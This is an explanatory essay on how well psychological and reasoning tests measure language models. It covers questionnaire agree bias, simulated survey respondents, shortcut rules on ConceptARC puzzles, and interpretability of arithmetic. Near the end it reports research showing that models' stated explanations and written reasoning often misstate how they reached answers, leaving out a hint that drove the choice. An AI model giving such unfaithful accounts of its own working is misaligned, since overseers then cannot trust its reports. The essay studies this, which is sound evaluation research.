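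### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

Across the 22 questions on the chemistry test, the share of students who answered a question correctly has a correlation of −0.07 with the share of chatbots that did. The correlation would be close to 1 if both groups found the same questions hard, as two similar groups of pupils usually do. With so few questions, the estimate is rough, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.4. Even a correlation of 0.4 would make a question's difficulty for students a poor guide to its difficulty for these chatbots.

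How closely language models' test answers match people's seems to depend on the subject. Researchers gave 18 models multiple-choice questions on reading, American history and economics, and compared the answers with people's. Agreement was better for reading comprehension than for the other subjects, but not very strong overall. Larger models put too much of their probability on a single option. If 60% of people choose A, 25% choose B and the rest split between C and D, a model that resembled people would give each option a probability close to the share of people who chose it. Raising the temperature setting could make the larger models' distributions more human-like, but the researchers still advised against using models in place of people to try out new exam questions, at least without further adjustment.

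Asking a model to judge difficulty can also work badly. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a language model wrote multiple-choice questions for data science courses and rated the difficulty of each one. Students gave 7,888 responses to 311 of the questions, and the model's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the difficulty students experienced. With about 25 responses per question, the measured difficulties are imprecise, but that much imprecision would weaken a real correlation without erasing it.

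The model's difficulty ratings followed the level it had assigned to each question in Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that ranks tasks from remembering facts up to evaluating and creating. The ratings also depended on the question's format. The model apparently rated a question as hard if it looked like the kind of question that ought to be hard. Whether the model can answer the question itself is a separate matter, but both results are a problem for a test-maker who hopes to skip the trial with students.

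### Questionnaires about personality and attitudes

Researchers have compared people and models more often on questionnaires, which have no right answers. In early work from 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave models a 50-item personality questionnaire. The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Psychologists call this tendency to agree with everything acquiescence, or agree bias. People show it too, so many questionnaires include reverse-scored items, where agreement lowers the score.

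Agree bias can make models appear to have different personalities. Suppose an anxiety scale has ten statements, and agreeing with any of them counts as a sign of anxiety. If two models differ only in how readily they agree, the more agreeable one will score higher on this scale and on any other written the same way. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* reports that, on questionnaires and tasks about personality and risk, response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. A ranking of models by their appetite for risk, for example, would therefore mostly reflect how they use the answer scale.

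Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of a questionnaire's reliability, can miss this. Alpha is high when the items on a scale correlate with one another, and a habit that affects every answer in the same way can raise those correlations even if the items have nothing else in common. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three models a newer questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality. The agree bias was as large as 1.5 points on the answer scale. A five-factor model fitted the answers far too poorly to be acceptable, even where alpha looked good.

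Other studies have also looked for the factors that psychologists find in people:

- **Two personality questionnaires.** Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three models. The factors in the GPT models' answers were mostly arbitrary. The first consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, so it probably reflected the wording of the statements more than any trait.
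- **A questionnaire on styles of humour.** *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) covers six models, none of which reproduced the questionnaire's four constructs. Subsamples of the human participants agreed closely with one another, so chance differences between samples are an unlikely explanation.
- **A questionnaire on how students manage their learning.** In theory it has five factors. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) reports four for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMa. Claude's five were not the expected five, since its answers merged learning strategies, interest in the subject and self-regulation into one factor.

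A larger study, which gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families, had a similar result. It used items adapted for language models, which the researchers had found could adequately cover the traits, unlike the original human items. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of 0.92 or more. The problem remained despite the adapted wording, which is some evidence that items such as "I like to go to parties" are not the only cause.

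*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) looks for structure in models' questionnaire answers without starting from the structure found in humans. Across 50 models and 45 questionnaires, the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 47.1% of it. A component of that size could reflect a real disposition on which models differ, or a shared habit of answering. Given how much agree bias explains elsewhere, a researcher would have to rule out a shared habit first.

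Some problems have no close equivalent in human testing. According to a study by Xie and colleagues, also described in the 25-model paper, major models refused to answer standard human scales nearly 30% of the time, and their scores shifted by 5–20% between translations of the same item. Human studies also have skipped items and faulty translations, but dropping 30% of the answers changes the test that psychologists validated.

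### Whether the answers predict behaviour

A questionnaire with an odd structure could still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. Scores on the tests of sexism, racism and morality mentioned earlier did not, and some correlated negatively with the model's behaviour on related tasks. In those cases, a company choosing the model with the lowest sexism score could end up with one that behaved worse.

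The 25-model study, which used a questionnaire written specifically for language models, supports the same conclusion. The models' descriptions of themselves were stable but did not predict their behaviour. This weakens the case that better wording would be enough to make such questionnaires valid. It also shows that consistent answers are not evidence of a trait, because a model can learn in training to describe itself in a fixed way that has little connection to how it acts. People also misdescribe themselves, but psychologists have long compared self-reports with friends' ratings and observed behaviour, so they know roughly how far to trust self-reports.

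Researchers disagree about the reason for these failures. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff consider two explanations in their paper on response bias. Human questionnaires may be the wrong instrument, since many items presuppose a body or a will, or models may lack stable human-like dispositions. Meyer and colleagues warn against settling on the second explanation too soon. They suggest watching how models behave across large, controlled sets of situations and working out the structure from the data, instead of asking models to describe themselves.

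### Evidence in favour of the scores

Some studies have found human-like structure in models' answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which reviews the validity of psychological research on language models, describes two. Ye and colleagues measured models' values from free text instead of ratings on a scale. The resulting profiles largely matched the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Lee and colleagues supplemented the usual self-descriptions with detailed scenarios in which the model chooses what to do. The traits then correlated as theory predicts. For example, more agreeable models scored much lower on the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

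These results suggest that the rating format causes part of the problem, since a bias toward agreeing is less able to distort free text or a choice between actions. They are weaker evidence that models have values or personalities. Models learn from text in which people who praise tradition also tend to praise conformity, and a model that has learned these associations would produce a Schwartz-like circle even if no values guided its behavior. Human answers have the same structure, but psychologists can also observe whether people who say they value generosity give more away.

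Serapio-García and colleagues, who reported reliable personality scores for some models, had the models answer as people who were described to them. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* therefore groups their work with studies that use models to simulate people, not with studies that assess the models themselves.

### Simulating a person and having a trait

Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer as a shy 50-year-old accountant. The answers are a prediction about shy accountants, and she can check them by asking real ones. If she instead asks the model to answer for itself and treats the score as a measure of the model's own shyness, she has to compare the score with how the model behaves when nobody has given it a role. Success in the first kind of study is therefore not evidence that a test measures a model's own traits.

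In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave 14 models the answers of 272 people on one psychological scale and asked them to predict each person's answers on six others. The models reproduced the pattern of correlations between scales seen in people, but made the correlations too strong. Part of this difference comes from measurement noise, which weakens the correlations between people's scores. If two traits correlate at 0.5 and each scale has a reliability of 0.8, the scores will correlate at only 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.4. The models' correlations were still higher after the researchers corrected for this. The simulated people followed typical personality patterns more closely than real people do.

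The researchers also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. In the large models trained to follow instructions, the arrangement of directions among these numbers matched the relationships between the scales. They did not find this in base models, which have not had that training. The result shows that some models represent how traits go together in people. A model could do this without having the traits itself, just as a novelist can know that anxious people are often gloomy and write a convincing anxious character without being anxious.

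In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) surveyed 263 employees in Lithuania with three established questionnaires, 68 items in all, and gave 37 models the profiles of real respondents to imitate. They scored how closely each set of answers matched the statistical properties of the real data, including its factors and reliability. The best language model scored 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the real answers of the 100 people it imitated.

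A Gaussian copula, a simple statistical method, scored 0.82 using only other employees' data. It generates artificial respondents by copying how often people chose each answer and how the answers correlated. A company with some survey data would therefore gain nothing on this measure by using a language model to produce more.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found specific errors:

- A simple classifier could distinguish every set of model answers from the human ones almost perfectly (a median of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).
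- The models used a narrower range of the answer scale. The standard deviation within a respondent's answers was 0.79, compared with 1.19 for people.
- Relationships learned from the models' answers predicted real employees worse than simply guessing the average would have. Those learned from human answers explained 28% of the variation.
- On four of seven paths by which one factor might influence another through a third, the models' answers showed a significant effect that the human data did not.

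Some of the simulation was accurate. When the researchers changed a respondent's job role, the models' answers shifted by 0.49 standard deviations, in the same direction as the human difference of 0.46. The models could rarely recite the questionnaires' items, and those that could did no better, so memorised items do not explain the match. The study covers one country and one subject, but it compares the models with a simple statistical method, which many studies of simulated respondents do not do.

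Simulated opinions may have similar problems. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using 52 questions about attitudes to measure how strongly one opinion predicts others. As the title indicates, they conclude that the simulated respondents distort that structure. Models may still be good at coarser predictions. In August 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* whose title states that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. A model could predict an experiment's average effect well but do badly at reproducing how one person's answers fit together.

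Differences between human and model answers matter when a test-maker uses simulated people to try out a new questionnaire. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared human and model answers to a questionnaire with one part about PCs and another about mobile devices. On the PC part, people chose the lowest of the four answers 21.5% of the time, compared with 0.18% for the models. An analyst with only the models' data would merge the two lowest answers and write harder items. The human data support keeping all four answers and adding easier items as well, because 14.2% of people chose the lowest answer throughout. The human and model data mostly flagged the same items for review, but the model data left out the people who struggle most with computers.

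A role can come close to being a trait if it is permanent, as when a company gives its assistant a character that affects everything it does for customers. Under the causal definition of validity, the question is then whether that character causes both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the character and checking whether the answers and behaviour change together. A role that a researcher assigns for one questionnaire and then removes does not provide this evidence.

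### How few models these findings rest on

Many of the studies above used between three and 50 models, and the chemistry study used six. Small samples are a serious problem for factor analysis, which depends on correlations between items. With six test-takers, two unrelated items will show a correlation of 0.81 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in 20. That threshold falls to 0.40 with 25 test-takers and 0.28 with 50. A questionnaire with 50 items has 1,225 pairs of items, so if no items were related, about 61 pairs would still reach the threshold for the sample size by chance.

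Researchers with only a few models therefore usually collect many answers from each, which is how the studies of personality and humour could analyse only three or six models. The answers vary with the run or the role, so researchers cannot use them to identify the dimensions on which models differ.

Larger samples exist for ability tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) says a valid factor analysis requires more than 100 test-takers, and it uses 156 models. A single factor explained 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a general capability, and also as a sign that the benchmarks measure much the same thing. The choice of models may have contributed to this result. If a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together, nearly all the tests would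 correlate because older children would do better on everything. A sample that mixes small, old models with large, new ones could have the same effect.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) has a much larger sample, with answers from 5,055 models to 858 questions. Its factors largely follow the benchmarks that supplied the questions. For example, school mathematics problems define a factor labeled quantitative reasoning, and questions about popular myths define one labeled misconception resistance. Because each benchmark has its own format and style, these factors could partly reflect how the questions are presented. Testing more models would not settle this, but changing the questions' format while keeping their content could. Neither analysis included people's answers, so neither can show whether its factors match the ones psychologists have found in people.

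## Right answers reached by unintended routes

Factor analysis shows which scores go together, but not how a test-taker arrived at any one answer. The best-known warning about this is the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who in 1904 answered questions by tapping his hoof and seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Some people suspected a hoax, but Hans could still perform when his trainer was away, and a German board that studied him concluded that his abilities were genuine.

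The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran control experiments. Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer, or if the horse could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans stopped tapping in response to slight changes in the questioner's expression. Questioners made these changes without meaning to, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

The horse Hans tapped the right numbers, but he got them from the questioner, so his answers were not evidence that he could do arithmetic. Cases like this are why the testing Standards include response processes among their five kinds of validity evidence. Pfungst investigated how Hans reached the right answers without needing to examine the horse's brain. He guessed at a method other than arithmetic, then created conditions in which the two methods would lead to different results.

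### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

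A model trained on web text has seen the alphabet in order many times, so it might continue familiar sequences without grasping the analogy. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in *Response* (2023) with an invented alphabet and wider gaps between letters. Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, and others made of symbols. Each prompt included the alphabet in its new order. If "b" and "u" have swapped places, the alphabet starts "a u c d".

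On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. The contrast was weaker on harder problems because everyone did badly. With three complications, such as reversed order or doubled letters, people scored 26% and GPT-4 about 20%.

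Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier version of these results in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. Solving problems with a shuffled alphabet requires finding each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting, so Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions. It then did about as well as people. Of its errors, 46% followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of the errors people made in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

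In Messick's terms, this reply treats counting as construct-irrelevant variance that lowered GPT-4's score. The defense is reasonable, but the experiment does not isolate counting. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code could write out its working first, so either the code or the written working could explain the improvement. The version with code was also tested on only 120 problems. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, so any trouble with counting must have arisen in the longer sequences.

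Counting also doesn't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used digit-grid puzzles with one blank, normally in the bottom right corner. When they moved the blank, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. When asked where the blank was, GPT-4 answered correctly in all nine trials.

These models are now several generations old, but a later one, Llama-3.1 70B, had the same weakness. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that it did worse the further an alphabet departed from the usual order. Neither study covers reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The best evidence about how reasoning models reach their answers comes from a different kind of puzzle.

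### The rules behind correct grids

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet meant the puzzles to measure a human-like ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a set of 100 puzzles, and newer models score close to the maximum on the original benchmark.

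Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Vikram Odouard and Mitchell introduced ConceptARC, a simpler variant of ARC, in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). The benchmark has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test cases.

Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute used it to study how models get their answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the main condition, the models received each grid as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. They had one attempt at each case and had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. The human results came from the 2023 study, whose online participants saw coloured pictures,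 drew their answers with an editing tool and described their rule.

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule captures the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind. An "unintended" rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and an "incorrect" rule does not fit the examples. The table gives results for models that had a medium reasoning budget and could run code. The last four columns divide the correct grids.

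| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

Excluding grids whose rules could not be classified, people used the intended rule for 91% of their correct grids. The usual summary, that about 70% of models' right answers and 90% of people's come by the intended route, is based on this calculation.

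In one puzzle, where numbers stand for colours, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was instead to take the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest. For the row 1, 3, 8, both rules give 3. For the row 5, 2, 9, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule gives 5. Claude's rule happened to give the right answer in the test case. A person looking at a picture could hardly make this mistake, because colours have no numerical order.

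Other unintended rules did not depend on the number codes. To find the bottom shape in an overlapping stack, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it. o3 solved a puzzle about extracting a repeated pattern by using a five-step procedure that trimmed rows and columns to their shortest repeating unit.

The gap between people and models is less certain than the summary suggests, because some of the rules people wrote could not be classified. If none of those were the intended rule, people gave the intended rule for 74% of their correct grids, about the same share as o3. If all of them were, the share would be 93%. The higher figures are more plausible, since someone who draws the right grid and then types nothing useful has probably lost patience, but this can't be confirmed from the data. Requiring both a correct grid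 and the intended rule would lower o3's score from 76% to 55%, and people's from 73% to between 54% and 68%.

People and models also saw the puzzles in different forms, and nobody has given people the digits that the models saw to test whether they would take the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that others had taken high scores with the same digits as proof of human-like abstraction. This is a fair criticism of those claims, but it leaves open how much of the difference comes from the solver and how much from the way the puzzle was presented.

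Models' rules also vary from one attempt to the next. Across three runs of 48 cases, each model's rules fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases. Over all its attempts at the digit versions, under four settings, o3 gave the intended rule at least once for 86% of the test cases. So o3 could often find the intended concept but did not always use it.

Accuracy scores can also understate what a model has understood. When the models received pictures instead of digits, o3 got only 29% of the grids right even with code, but stated the intended rule in 40% of cases. It often understood the puzzle but misread the size of the grid or misplaced a shape.

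### The same rule on new cases

A solver that depends on the number codes should do worse if the codes change. Beger and colleagues tested this with a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the public evaluation sets of ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Over two runs, accuracy on ARC fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The experiment is preliminary and covers one model. The model may also find unfamiliar symbols harder to read for reasons unrelated to the codes, but even then part of its original score depended on a notation meant to be arbitrary.

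A simpler check is to test a model on more grids that follow the same rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote software to generate 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, with ten test grids each. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

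If the model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in about 1% of puzzles. It did so more often than that, so its successes cluster, as they would if it had found a general rule for some puzzles and a partial one for others. Careless slips also matter, since a solver who has the right rule but makes a mistake on 5% of grids would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues did not test people on the new puzzles, so nobody knows how much of the shortfall is specific to models. One correct grid is weak evidence that a model has the rule.

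*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) draws on the 400 original ARC training puzzles to test whether models can use a puzzle's rule in several ways. Besides producing the usual output grid, a model has to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84–89% of the ordinary output grids right, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 got 63% and 73%. When the models had to pass all five new tasks for the same puzzle, their scores fell by 25 to 52 percentage points, to 21–58%.

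Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks, since one that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5.4's performance on five different tasks with its performance on one task repeated five times, using 20 puzzles that it had solved completely before. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with different tasks and in 20.2% with the repeated task. Without the task of inventing an example, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Using different tasks may therefore reveal little more than repeating the same one.

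The study also found that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its program agreed with its wrong answer only 21% of the time. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a correct program should almost always disagree with a wrong answer. The figure does confirm that models sometimes fail to apply rules they can write down. People do too, as when a teacher who can explain long division makes a mistake in it. The study did not test people on the five tasks, so it cannot show how their consistency compares with the models'.

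On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time. Output accuracy also fell, so part of the drop came from the new puzzles being harder. The original puzzles had been public for years, and at least two of the companies had reportedly trained on them, which could also have inflated the earlier scores.

### How a model adds two numbers

Behavioural tests like these can only suggest how a model reached its answer, while interpretability research examines the model's internal computations directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable copy of the model to follow how one internal feature (a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning) influences another.

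Researchers found that a language model added two numbers using two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

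The model's explanation is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but according to the trace it is not what the model did. The model probably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add separately. The trace is limited because it relies on a copy that only approximates the model, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

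The invented rotation model has this kind of relation to a student. The two routes to 95 would also lead to different mistakes. A student who forgets to carry gets 85, but can't make that mistake on 32 + 54, which needs no carrying. A model whose estimate is too far off would be wrong by ten on either sum, and its answer could be too high or too low.

Researchers have also looked inside models for the ability disputed in the letter-string studies. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B. Their kind of problem shows a pattern such as ABA, made of arbitrary words, and asks the model to complete another sequence in the same way. "Cup, tree, cup" might be followed by "lamp, road", and the answer is "lamp". They traced three steps:

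- Parts of the model's early layers replace each word with its role in the pattern (A or B).
- Parts of the middle layers predict the next role.
- Parts of the later layers look up the word that has this role.

A shortcut based on familiar words would not need roles, so this result supports Webb's side of the dispute. Webb is one of the researchers, so independent confirmation would be useful. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the mechanism also appears on letter-string analogies and in three families of models. Four older and smaller GPT-2 models lack a robust version of its first step and do badly on the pattern task.

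A model can have the mechanism and still give a wrong answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) finds a similar circuit in two small models working on letter-string problems. When the first letter had to move back one place in the alphabet, one of the models got that letter right only 24% of the time after two examples, though it always got unchanged letters right.

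*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) comes closest to a controlled demonstration that models can get the same score by different routes. Researchers trained models on pattern problems, and those given few words and few rules first solved the problems with simple statistics. They developed a symbolic mechanism only with further training. A tester who looked only at success on those problems could have missed the change.

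### What written reasoning can show

The models in the ConceptARC study stated their rules as part of their answers, so the rules are a form of self-description, like the account of carrying the 1. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, even when the grid was wrong. The two matched in more than 90% of the cases they could judge, and they took this as evidence that the rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles.

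The addition example shows why that check is too weak on its own. The model said it carried the 1, which does give 95, but it had reached the answer another way. A model could likewise reach the right grid by a shortcut and then state the intended rule because it sounds like a good explanation.

The check is more informative when the rule is wrong for the test grid. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two, and its grid was wrong. A model that had really removed the top and bottom objects would have no reason to produce a wrong grid and a strange rule that accounts for it. Such mistakes are common enough to be useful evidence, since 52% of o3's incorrect grids came with an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Stated intended rules deserve more doubt than stated unintended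 ones, so the 70–80% for models could be an overestimate.

The same caution applies to the 91% for people. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

Reasoning models write much longer accounts of their working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete these accounts are. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Someone reading the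 reasoning would usually have seen a plausible argument for the option without learning that the hint had caused the choice.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence despite this result. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in the text. But if a calculation is too long for the model to do in one pass, it has to write down intermediate results and read them to continue. Researchers can test whether a model relies on its text by cutting the text short or inserting a mistake, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the text was part of the process, though it may still omit something else that influenced the answer.

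### Whether the route matters

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. He imagined a machine whose programmers had written down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the exchange so far and prints its next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person for the hour, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster and that the only intelligence involved would be the programmers'.

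Critics object that nobody could build such a machine because the number of possible conversations is too large. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing against the claim that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity to behave in certain ways. In real tests, though, the number of possible inputs matters. A ten-by-ten grid with ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, many more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No stored table could cover every input even for a single rule, so a system that is right on randomly generated grids of that size must have a more compact method of working out the answers.

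A defender of behavioural tests can reply to Block that different mechanisms can produce the same ability. Hilary Putnam and other philosophers made this argument about mental states in the 1960s. An octopus, for example, could feel pain even though its brain is quite unlike a human one. Similarly, a schoolchild and a pocket calculator can both add, though they use different mechanisms. On this view, the two-path method of Claude 3.5 Haiku is another way to add.

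These positions conflict less than they seem to. Block's machine is a case against one kind of mechanism, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system must work as people do. The recall model, unlike the rotation model, resembles his machine because it looks up answers that somebody else worked out.

Unlike Block's machine, the models in the ConceptARC study worked out most of their unintended rules from a few examples, which is roughly what ARC tests. Some of these rules are close to the intended concept. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule for deleting cells depended on whether they touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. An area connected to the edge is outside in a reasonable sense, though a rule that checks one cell at a time might delete only the outer layer of a thick shape. Requiring the human route would count both this rule and the sorting of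 colour numbers as failures. That seems wrong, because only the sorting depends on something irrelevant to the puzzle.

Many mechanisms can realise one ability, but it is also a mistake to count every route to a correct grid as one of them. Claude's rule about the second smallest number gave a correct grid, but it fails when the colours change, so it does not realise the ability to find the middle of a row.

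On a middle view that handles both cases, process matters to the extent that it changes behaviour on new problems. The rule about numbers fails on a new row, so the score overstated what Claude had learned. The rule about empty areas works wherever the shapes are thin, so an evaluator can credit it within that range. This view also fits Pfungst's method, since he found conditions in which Hans answered wrongly and so showed that the horse could not do arithmetic.

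The middle view depends on which new cases an evaluator tries. Claude's rule about bounding boxes would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, because the bottom shape in those grids happened to fill the smallest share of its box. More grids of the same kind would not have exposed the rule. An evaluator would have to build a stack whose bottom shape filled more of its box than the others did, and she would think to do this only if she already suspected the rule. Pfungst similarly hid the questioner's face to test a cue he suspected.

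Testers can use fewer cases to assess people than to assess models, as Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper on "Potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend. A few well-chosen questions can show that a student understands a concept because students misunderstand it in a limited number of familiar ways, and the questions rule those out. A model may misunderstand the concept in ways that no student would, and can then pass the same questions without understanding it. For example, test-makers expect some pupils to confuse the middle of a row with its end, but they have no reason to write a question that catches someone who sorts colours by number.

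An evaluator who cannot test every case can use evidence of how a system reaches its answers to decide which cases to test and how far to trust the results. If a trace shows the two-path method, the evaluator can test sums for which the estimate is likely to be poor. If a system's stated rule mentions number codes, the evaluator can change the codes. When Beger and colleagues did this, GPT-5.2's score fell.

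How a system reaches its answers matters more directly when the claim is about how it reasons. Beger and colleagues accept that a system looking for new patterns in protein sequences may do well to reason differently from people, since scientists can check its predictions in the laboratory. But they think systems that work with people need to share people's concepts so that they can explain themselves. o3's five-step procedure for trimming rows gave a well-defined answer to its puzzle, but a pupil who asked why that was the answer would learn little from it.

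## How testing conditions change what an AI score shows

A shortcut can make a test-taker look more able than it is, and a badly matched test can hide an ability that the test-taker has. Cognitive scientists describe both errors using the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1960s distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion.

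### Competence and performance

The psychologist Chaz Firestone thinks researchers neglect the distinction between performance and competence when they compare people with machines. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), he points out that native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" although they know the past tense of "swim". They also get lost in long nested sentences because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, on the other hand, lacks knowledge of the language.

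Infants and animals may fail a test because they lack an ability or because something else stops them from showing it. Psychologists try to separate the two explanations by removing the obstacle. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore had them watch puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract was not the whole explanation.

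Some people object that a machine can't be competent because it has no "knowledge". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid the word. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Because a model's defenders could blame any failure on the conditions, a claim of hidden competence should come with a prediction, as in the infant studies, that changing a particular condition will bring the ability out.

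### Firestone's rules for a fair comparison

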